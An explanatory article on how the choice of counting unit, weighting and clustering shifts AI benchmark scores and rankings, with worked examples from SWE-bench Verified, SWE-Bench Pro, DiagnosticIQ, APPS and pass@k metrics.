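# How the choice of counting unit changes headline numbers in AI benchmarks and incident databases

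## What a counting unit is and how it moves a number

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. An AI incident database collects records of harm or near harm involving AI systems, and people usually quote a total from it for some period. Both figures depend on what counts as one problem or one incident. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, counts each software issue as one problem, although a handful of large projects supply most of the issues. Security statistics often count CVE IDs, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, and one ID may cover a single bug or many.

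A counting unit is whatever counts as one in a total or in the denominator of a rate. Changing the unit can change the headline number even when the records stay the same, and on a benchmark it can change which model ranks first.

### Splitting, merging and weighting

Three choices determine the counting unit. The first is where to split. A passage of text with sixteen questions about it can be one problem or sixteen, and a crash that injures three people can be one event or three. The second is what to merge. Ten news articles about one chatbot failure are ten reports (a report is a document or filing about an event), but most people would call the failure itself one incident. The third is how similar records must be for deduplication, which means removing or merging records that describe the same thing or nearly the same thing.

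Weighting is easier to overlook because keeping the default of equal weights is also a choice. A benchmark's instances (single scored items) often come in families, groups that share a source, template or codebase, so success on one predicts success on the others. If every instance counts equally, large families dominate the score. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of software-verification proofs in the Lean language, has 500 tasks. Four projects supply 238 of them, while nine repositories have fewer than ten each, so four projects carry nearly half the weight in a plain average.

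The same problem occurs with models on a leaderboard. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) measures how often two entries score within five percentage points of each other. On a 43-entry snapshot of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, the rate is 16.7% if every pair of entries counts equally. It falls to 12.0% if entries are grouped into blocks by model name, pairs within a block are excluded, and every pair of blocks counts equally.

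Scope is a separate decision about what the count includes. An incident database that decides to include near misses has set its scope, but it still has to choose a unit to determine whether five articles about one near miss count as one or five. Changing the unit divides or weights the same material differently, without adding or removing any as a change of scope would.

Changing which items are counted can change a comparison, just as changing the counting unit can. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance. With one question as the unit throughout, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.8 percentage points on the full set, and by 0.8 points on the 5,180 questions that remain after excluding those that ask for the wrong action instead of the right one.

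### Three averages from one set of results

Suppose a benchmark has F families. Family f holds n(f) instances, and a model solves k(f) of them. With all sums running over families, the three scores are:

- Per-instance average = Σ k(f) / Σ n(f)
- Per-family average = (1/F) × Σ [k(f) / n(f)]
- All-variants score = (number of families with k(f) = n(f)) / F

The per-instance average is the share of all instances solved. The per-family average is the mean of the families' success rates. In the all-variants score, a family earns credit only if the model solves every instance in it.

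Take a made-up benchmark of 100 instances, with one family of 60 and four families of 10.

| Model | Solved in the family of 60 | Solved in each family of 10 | Per-instance average | Per-family average | All-variants score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 54 | 4 | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Y | 30 | 8 | 62% | 74% | 0% |

Model X solves 54 of the 60 instances in the largest family and 16 of the 40 in the other four, for a total of 70. Model Y solves 30 and 32, for a total of 62, so X leads by eight points when each instance counts equally. When each family counts equally, Y leads by 24 points. X's success rate is 90% in the largest family and 40% in each of the others, which averages 50%, while Y's rates are 50% and 80%, which average 74%. Neither model solves every variant in any family, so both get an all-variants score of zero.

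The two averages differ only in the weight they give the large family, which is 60% in the per-instance average and 20% in the per-family average. X and Y tie when that weight is 50%. More generally, the per-instance average minus the per-family average equals the covariance between family size and success rate, divided by the mean family size. The two averages therefore agree when success rate is uncorrelated with size. X does best on the large family, so counting by instance instead of by family raises its score by 20 points. Y does worst on that family, so its score falls by 12 points.

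Medical statisticians know this effect from trials that randomize whole hospitals or villages instead of individual patients. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish the average effect over participants from the average effect over clusters, which can differ when outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size. The choice of which effect to estimate can determine whether a treatment appears to have an effect at all. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* re-analyzed one published trial and obtained an odds ratio of 1.83 (p = 0.03) for one target effect and 1.38 (p = 0.17) for another. These targets differed in more than how they weighted clusters, so not all of the gap is due to cluster size.

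The two rankings of X and Y can both be valid because they measure different things. A company whose incoming work resembles the benchmark, with 60% of it in the large family, should probably use the per-instance average. De Silva and colleagues give a similar reason for devoting 58% of their questions to air handling units, saying that these are the most common equipment at most sites. If a family is large only because a template made variants easy to produce, its size is weak evidence of anyone's workload, and the per-family average seems the better measure of breadth.

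The all-variants score suits a user who needs reliability across versions of the same job, but it can drop sharply as families grow. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each instance would complete a family of 10 about 35% of the time and a family of 60 about 0.2% of the time, so all-variants scores are hard to compare between benchmarks with different family sizes. The score can change how models rank even when families are small. On a variant of DiagnosticIQ with reworded and reordered questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answers 59.9% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4%. When credit requires a correct answer to both the original and the altered version, Gemini leads, 51.5% to 48.0%. This result should be read with some caution because two weaker models in the same table score higher on the stricter measure than on the looser one, which would be impossible with a true all-variants score.

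DiagnosticIQ also provides a real example to set beside the X and Y table. Its questions come from 118 maintenance rules written by experts, and the questions from each rule form a natural family. De Silva and colleagues scored the same answers to the 5,180 selection questions in four ways.

| Model | Every question equal | Every rule equal | Every equipment type equal | Rules equal within a type, then types equal |
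|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first under every weighting, but the models in second and third place change when equipment types count equally. The rankings shift much less than in the invented example, and outside the top five no model moves more than two positions. A reversal like that of X and Y requires models that are strong in families of different sizes.

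### Why a hundred related instances are worth fewer than a hundred

The counting unit affects a score's precision as well as its value. A model that understands a template will tend to solve most of the instances made from it, so the results on those instances are not independent, and the fortieth success adds little information beyond the first few. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found evidence of such dependence among its test items.

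The standard measure of the loss is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. It is the true variance of an average divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For families of equal size m it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two instances of the same family, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between families. The formula comes from counting terms. The variance of a sum of m scores contains m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. The total is therefore m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] variances, where independent scores would give only m.

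The effective sample size is the number of instances divided by the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 100 instances in five families carry as much information as about 9.5 independent instances. Making each family ten times as large raises the effective sample size only to 9.95, and it can never exceed 10, the number of families divided by ρ. Getting much more information therefore requires new families.

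When families differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends the average size as a reasonable value for m. This works if the sizes are similar. In the X and Y benchmark, the average size is 20, but the typical instance belongs to a much larger family. Counting the covariances directly gives an m of 40 (the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of instances), which lowers the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 from 9.5 to 4.9.

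Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that even with ρ = 0.1, a safety test with 25 prompts per template has an effective sample size of about 29% of its prompt count. It adds that clustering raises the probability of seeing no failures, so a clean result on prompts from a few templates is weaker evidence than the prompt count suggests.

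The formula's correction is accurate only if ρ is. De Silva and colleagues put the correlation within a rule at about 0.90. With roughly 44 questions per rule, that gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130, which looks too severe. When they computed intervals with the rule as the unit, the intervals were 3.2 times wider than the question-level ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample closer to 500. They call the formula's correction the looser bound, and the measured ratio is safer to quote.

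### Clustered standard errors

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary with a fresh set of questions, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for grouped data, to AI evaluation. The ordinary formula assumes that questions are independent. The clustered formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same family, equal to the product of their deviations from the overall mean. If questions in a family tend to be answered right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The correlations come from the data, so nobody has to assume a single value of ρ.

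Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared the two formulas on results from the company's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM contains the same school math problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
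| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Dividing each question count by the square of the ratio gives a rough effective sample size: about 1,030 for DROP, 2,900 for RACE-H and 700 for MGSM. RACE-H's effective sample is almost three times as large as DROP's, though it has only about a third as many questions.

People often repeat the factor of three without the other two rows, and sometimes give the wrong cause. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements these methods, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure is for different questions about a shared passage. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering questions into families by the "unit of randomization", meaning whatever the benchmark's makers drew independently, such as the passage.

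Clustering by family raises the standard error of X's 70% score from 4.6 points to 13.4. X leads by eight points when instances are weighted equally, with a clustered standard error of about 21 points, and Y leads by 24 points when families are weighted equally, with a clustered standard error of 16. The weighting reverses the ranking on these five families, but five are too few to establish whether X or Y would lead on others.

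They may be too few even to trust those standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped error only for large samples. They simulated benchmarks with a known true accuracy, in families of five questions, and checked how often the intervals contained the truth. With few families, the clustered intervals were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represents the families had the right coverage at every size they tried, from two families to 60. The simulation favored this model because the data came from the same kind of model, but they report that it generally does no worse than the standard method when its assumptions don't match the data. They don't object to using the central limit theorem on benchmarks with thousands of questions.

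The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a hierarchical Bayesian framework for evaluation data with nested levels. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, proposes a related class of models. It also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. This distinction determines when clustering matters. A claim only that X solved 70 of these 100 instances needs no correction for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but most readers want to know how a model would perform on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

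When two models answer the same questions, a family that is hard for both lowers both scores, and the effect cancels in the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore warns that the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction for comparisons between its models. Miller instead applies the clustered formula to the question-by-question differences. The result then depends on whether one model's advantage is concentrated in particular families, as it is with X and Y.

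Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test in 14 subjects. The top ten models on a public leaderboard have nine gaps between neighbors. Four of these gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably (at the 5% level with 80% power) when questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when subjects were treated as families. The median correlation of the differences within a subject was only 0.001, but the effect of a correlation grows with the number of questions in a subject, which averages about 859. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to detect their gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

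In other cases the correction changes little. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compared proposals in 1,200 pairs drawn from 200 sets of literature. Resampling whole sets instead of pairs widened its intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, Huang found that resampling the 12 code repositories instead of individual tasks widened the interval for the near-tie rate only from 0.021 to 0.024. That rate describes pairs of leaderboard entries, and a single model's score may be more sensitive to the change.

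All of these corrections require someone to define the families, which is another decision about splitting and merging. Kotawala reran the MMLU-Pro analysis with other groupings. The original four gaps were undetectable with random groups, five were with half-subjects, and all nine were with groups by difficulty. Difficulty is a doubtful basis for a family, though, because it came from the models' own scores. Even with a clear definition, families can be misidentified from the records. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, discloses that an earlier version of its analysis inferred families from item names and treated two of its four tasks as having none. A provenance field in the dataset showed that both tasks had families. Correcting the intervals did not change the paper's conclusions.

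## SWE-bench: one GitHub issue as the unit

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in existing software. Its test problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers store each project's code in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the test problems from merged pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. The system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and must produce a patch (a file of edits) that resolves the issue.

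### From a merged change to an instance

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved at least one issue and that changed the project's test files. They ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept the candidate only if the software installed, the tests ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped candidates whose tests called functions that the human fix had introduced, since a model could hardly guess their names. The remaining 2,294 candidates are the instances of SWE-bench.

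The counting unit is strictly the pull request rather than the issue. Each instance's identifier includes the pull request's number, and if the pull request resolves several issues, their texts normally go into one problem statement. The difference can determine whether a system gets credit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an instance from the algebra library SymPy whose pull request fixed three issues. The problem statement covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue in the statement, failed the tests for the other two and scored zero.

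SWE-bench counts an instance as solved only if all its designated tests pass, with no partial credit. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check that the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A missing test result counts as a failure, as does a patch that the evaluation software can't apply.

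Scoring each test separately would distort the results. The average instance has 120.8 tests, of which only 9.1 are fail-to-pass, so a patch that changed nothing would pass about 92% of all tests. The instance with the most tests has 9,459 and would count as much as 78 average ones. Requiring a patch to pass every test avoids both problems and matches what a maintainer wants from a fix, but a correct patch can fail because of one bad test.

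### How much Django weighs

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 instances, with three engineers checking each one for vague descriptions and unfair tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 instances that passed the review. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can prove that their fixes to these 500 instances are correct. It counts 231 instances from Django, a framework for building websites, and 185 from the next four repositories combined. Flask, a smaller web framework, supplies one.

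| Repository | Instances in SWE-bench | Instances in SWE-bench Verified | Share of Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | 386 | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | 187 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | 95 | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | 110 | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | 119 | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | 57 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | 44 | 8 | 1.6% |
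| seaborn | 22 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | 11 | 1 | 0.2% |

These weights result mostly from the filters. Django and Matplotlib each had between 16,500 and 17,000 pull requests, but 850 of Django's became instances, compared with only 184 of Matplotlib's. The human review then raised Django's share from 37% to 46%. So a repository's weight depends heavily on how often its programmers link a change to an issue and add a test that the benchmark's software can run. The weight is weak evidence of how much work the project involves.

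Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the small and uneven set of repositories limits how well a score carries over to other software. Dividing one by the sum of the repositories' squared shares of the issues gives 3.9 for Verified, so by this measure its 12 repositories offer about as much variety as four with equal numbers of issues.

The public SWE-bench leaderboard ranks systems by the percentage of instances solved. Suppose a system solves 85% of the Django instances and 60% of those in every other repository. Its leaderboard score is 71.6%, but its per-family average, which is the mean of its rates on the 12 repositories, is 62.1%. For a programmer who works on some other Python project, 62.1% is a better guide than 71.6%, and the 60% rate outside Django is better than both.

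The second average gives Flask's single issue as much weight as all 231 of Django's, so solving it would add 8.3 points to a system's score. Together with seaborn's two issues, it would determine a sixth of the total. On a leaderboard where neighboring systems are often a point or less apart, these three issues could decide the order at the top. This seems a good reason not to make the equal-repository average the headline number on Verified, but it doesn't justify leaving out the repository rates. A simple compromise would be to publish one score for Django and one for everything else.

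### Whether the ranks change

A leaderboard score alone only loosely limits the equal-repository average. A system that solves 400 of the 500 instances could average from 37.5% across repositories, if its failures fill the smallest ones, to 96.4%, if all its failures are in Django. Real systems are unlikely to come near either extreme, but calculating a system's actual average requires its results by repository.

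In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues published results for the five models they tested on the full SWE-bench. The models received the files that the human fix had edited, so they didn't have to search for them. Two of the five, the SWE-Llama models, are open models that the team trained for the task.

| Model | Every instance equal | Every repository equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 4.0% | 4.4% |
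| SWE-Llama 7b | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 (on a quarter of the instances) | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The order stays the same, but Claude 2's lead over SWE-Llama 13b shrinks from 0.8 points to about 0.2. The right-hand column is approximate because the repository rates appear to leave out instances for which a model produced no patch. The Flask objection also applies to these results, since SWE-Llama 13b solved one of the 11 Flask instances in the full benchmark and Claude 2 solved none. That one fix adds 0.76 points to SWE-Llama 13b's equal-repository average and 0.04 to its ordinary score, and a second would have put it first in the equal-repository average.

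Grouping instances by whether the human fix edits one file or several does change the top of the Verified leaderboard. *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks*, an analysis of the leaderboard as of December 25, 2024, separates the 429 single-file instances from the 71 multi-file ones. The last column of the table below gives the two groups equal weight.

| System | All instances | One file | Several files | Both groups equal |
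|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% | 60.6% | 21.1% | 40.9% |
| devlo | 54.2% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 39.8% |
| OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1 | 53.0% | 57.6% | 25.4% | 41.5% |

OpenHands moves from third to first, but its lead is slim. It solved 18 of the multi-file instances and Amazon's system solved 15, and one more multi-file success for Amazon would have restored the original leader. Still, a team whose changes usually touch several files would have had some reason to try OpenHands first, which the published ranking did not show.

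### The missing 23 instances

The denominator can be smaller than 500 because developers have often left out instances that won't run reliably on some machines, for example when a test needs network access. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 instances and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the problem instances and used all 500. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, uses 484.

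GPT-5 scored 74.9% at its release in August 2025, or about 357 of 477 instances. Counting the 23 missing instances as failures would lower the score to about 71.5% of 500, and counting them all as successes would raise it to about 76%. People usually quote 74.9% beside scores out of 500, which assumes that GPT-5 would have solved the missing instances at the same rate as the rest.

That assumption is probably close to the truth. Epoch AI checked the effect of its own 16 exclusions on GPT-5 Mini, whose score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one system had already solved 11 of the 16, so they weren't unusually hard. The exclusions could move a score by at most 3.2 points. But these findings may not hold for OpenAI's 23 exclusions, so a two-point lead for a model scored on 477 issues over one scored on 500 shouldn't count for much until someone runs the first model on the other 23.

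### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI questioned a much larger part of the denominator. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 Verified instances that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch might not have, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description, as in the SymPy example. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

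The 59.4% is a share of the instances OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 instances, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had estimated that 5% to 10% of instances were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 instances that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. OpenAI searched a larger pool with more reviewers, so its higher count isn't surprising. Both audits looked only at instances that models tended to fail, so neither could find flaws in the ones that models pass.

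Removing the flawed instances would not give a clean score either. The best result that OpenAI cited was 80.9%, or about 404 instances solved. With 82 instances gone, that system's score could be anywhere from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of the 82 it had solved. That number may not be close to zero, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had learned about them in training. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

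OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Patches that should have failed

Bad tests can also accept wrong patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more tests and ran them on patches submitted to the leaderboard. They also fixed the program that reads test results from the logs, because it had misread some test names. Together, these changes exposed 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly accepted.

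The counting unit here is one system's patch for one instance, so a single instance with inadequate tests can add dozens to the total. The new tests revealed only 36 such instances. Of the 345 patches, 176 were on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 instances, and 169 were on the Verified leaderboard. On Verified, the new tests caught 92 patches and the repaired log reader caught 79 (a few failed both checks), so nearly half of the correction there came from the log reader repair rather than stronger tests.

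The corrections changed 11 of the 45 ranks on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite. The average Verified system lost fewer than four patches, or about 0.75 percentage points. Amazon's system lost seven and devlo lost three, which left the top two tied at 53.6%. Elsewhere, the corrections only broke a tie. For example, two systems that had both scored 50.0% ended up at 49.4% and 49.2%.

In *SWE-ABS*, which has the same lead author, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a far larger problem. They had a model write patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and then write tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 systems on Verified, or 19.8%. As a share of all 500 instances, the same loss lowered the average system's score by 14.6 points. The leading system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

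They also ran the older UTBoost tests on the same 30 systems, which shows how little a count of changed ranks reveals.

| Tests added | Average loss | Ranks changed, of 30 | Correlation between old and new ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 0.7 points | 24 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS | 14.6 points | 30 | 0.82 |

When systems' scores are very close, a trivial correction can move most of them by a place. The average loss and the rank correlation are much better guides to how much to trust the leaderboard.

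The 62.2% score also has problems. In 53 of the 500 instances, the strengthened tests required details of the human fix, so the researchers had to revise those tests. When they left out the 53 instances instead, the average loss was 11.2 points. More fundamentally, the method only re-examines patches that had passed, so it can lower a score but not raise it. OpenAI's audit found that some tests reject correct patches, which makes scores too low. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so the true success rate of these systems on Verified remains unclear.

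### SWE-Bench Pro and the cap on repositories

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, addresses the weighting problem by including at most 100 instances per repository. The limit is meant to keep a model from gaining an advantage by being especially good at one project. The tasks are also meant to be harder, with human fixes that average 107 lines across four files. The benchmark has 1,865 instances from 41 repositories, divided into a public set of 731, a held-out set of 858 and a commercial set of 276 from startups' private code.

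The paper describes the limit inconsistently. Its introduction gives a range of 50 to 100 instances per repository with a "strict cap" of 100, while a later section gives "50-100+". The commercial set averages about 15 instances across its 18 repositories, so the minimum of 50 can't apply to every repository. Repositories in the public set have 20 to 96 instances, within the cap but sometimes below the minimum, according to *Reference Tables*, an analysis by the software company nilenso of two models' runs on 730 of the 731 instances. By the measure that made Verified's 12 repositories equivalent to four, Pro's 11 public repositories are equivalent to ten.

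The same analysis gives success rates by repository, so the two averages can be compared directly.

| Repository | Instances | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ansible | 96 | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| openlibrary | 91 | 54.9% | 42.9% |
| flipt | 85 | 32.9% | 17.6% |
| qutebrowser | 79 | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| teleport | 76 | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| webclients | 65 | 41.5% | 21.5% |
| vuls | 62 | 43.5% | 32.3% |
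| navidrome | 57 | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| element-web | 55 | 32.7% | 36.4% |
| NodeBB | 44 | 25.0% | 38.6% |
| tutanota | 20 | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| **Every instance equal** | 730 | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| **Every repository equal** | 730 | 41.9% | 36.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 7.4 points when instances count equally and by 5.5 when repositories do. Weighting repositories equally helps GPT-5 because it is ahead only in the three smallest. The change matters more for how certain the lead is. The standard error, clustered by repository, is about 2.4 points for the first gap and 3.0 for the second. The first gap is about three standard errors and the second is less than two, so it's doubtful whether Sonnet 4.5 would also have the higher average on a new set of repositories. Even these standard errors are rough, because there are only 11 repositories.

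Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. The top score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later 2026 post, reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on Pro's public set. Newer models may have scored higher on both. Looser limits on the runs may explain part of the rise on Pro. Deng and colleagues' paper gives 23.3% as the score of GPT-5 at medium effort with a $2 cost limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% without it.

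In the same post, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public instances as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That is a share of the full public set, while the 59.4% from its earlier audit was a share of 138 difficult instances, so the two percentages don't show that Pro is the cleaner benchmark. The audits found flaws in 16% of all Verified instances and in 27% to 34% of all public Pro instances.

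This also makes the top Pro score hard to interpret. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and nothing else would score between 66% and 73%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 8 to 14 points from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the agents put only 4.1% of the benchmark in that category and the engineers 9.4%. The remaining points must come from tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions, where a model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix.

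## Variants and repeated attempts in code-generation tests

SWE-bench gives credit only when a patch passes every designated test. Simpler coding benchmarks, in which a model writes a short program from a description, can use the same rule or give partial credit. They can also differ in how they count repeated attempts at a problem and multiple versions of it. Depending on these rules, the same outputs can produce very different scores.

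### Test cases and whole problems

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports scores under both rules. APPS has 10,000 Python problems from programming websites, half of them in a test set that averages 21.2 test cases per problem. The "test case average" is the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passes, averaged over problems. "Strict accuracy" is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case. If each problem is a family and each test case an instance, the test case average is the per-family average and strict accuracy is the all-variants score.

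GPT-Neo 2.7B, the best model in the paper, had a test case average of 10.15% and a strict accuracy of 1.12%, or about 56 of 5,000 problems. On the 1,000 hardest problems, it passed 6.54% of the test cases on average but solved none of the problems.

The counting unit can also change which model ranks higher. On the 3,000 interview-level problems, GPT-Neo beat GPT-2 1.5B on test case average, 9.85% to 9.11%, but lost on strict accuracy, 0.57% to 0.70%. The gap in strict accuracy is only about four problems, so neither model was clearly better.

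Hendrycks and colleagues included the lenient score because strict accuracy could hide progress while models were weak. They expected that later work might drop the lenient score, and OpenAI's Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), did so within months.

Strict accuracy depends on how thorough the tests are. Some APPS problems have only two or three test cases. GPT-Neo passed 18 of these, but a manual check found that nine of the 18 programs were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues put the false positive rate below 1% because they divided by all the problems with two or three tests that the model had not truly solved. The nine wrong programs are about 16% of the roughly 56 that passed in total.

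Newer models still show the gap between partial and full credit. *FindStatBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for combinatorial mathematics, and it sorts their programs by whether they pass all, some or none of the tests. The percentages below are shares of all 2,329 tasks, with missing submissions counted as failures.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
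| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.3% | 75.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% | 56.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks fifth of these six models in the first column and first in the second. Few people would rank models by whether they pass at least one test, but a model's test case average must lie between its two columns. These ranges overlap enough that Haiku could have a higher average than Sonnet despite solving 256 fewer tasks.

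### One success in k attempts, or k successes

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs such an agent to work every time.

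For a task with n attempts and c successes, the estimators are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. C(n−c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task. With only two failures, any three attempts must include a success, so pass@3 is 100%. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 include only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. The ordinary success rate, which equals both pass@1 and pass^1, is 80%.

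A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power k. It gives 51% in this example, and it overestimates pass^k on average. The error can be larger when k is close to n. For a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts, the simpler method gives 36% for pass^20, while the τ-bench estimator gives zero.

Pass@k can make a weak model look strong. Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory APPS problems with one attempt, 9.65% with five and 25% with a thousand. Pass@k is a fair measure if there is a way to pick out the right program, such as a good set of tests. Without one, a user doesn't know which of the thousand programs to run.

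The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 depends on how a model's successes are spread over tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves each task half the time also has a 50% success rate, but it scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, shows this pattern in current models. It ran each model eight times and published pass^k for every k.

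| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 22% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 11% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 20% | 18% |
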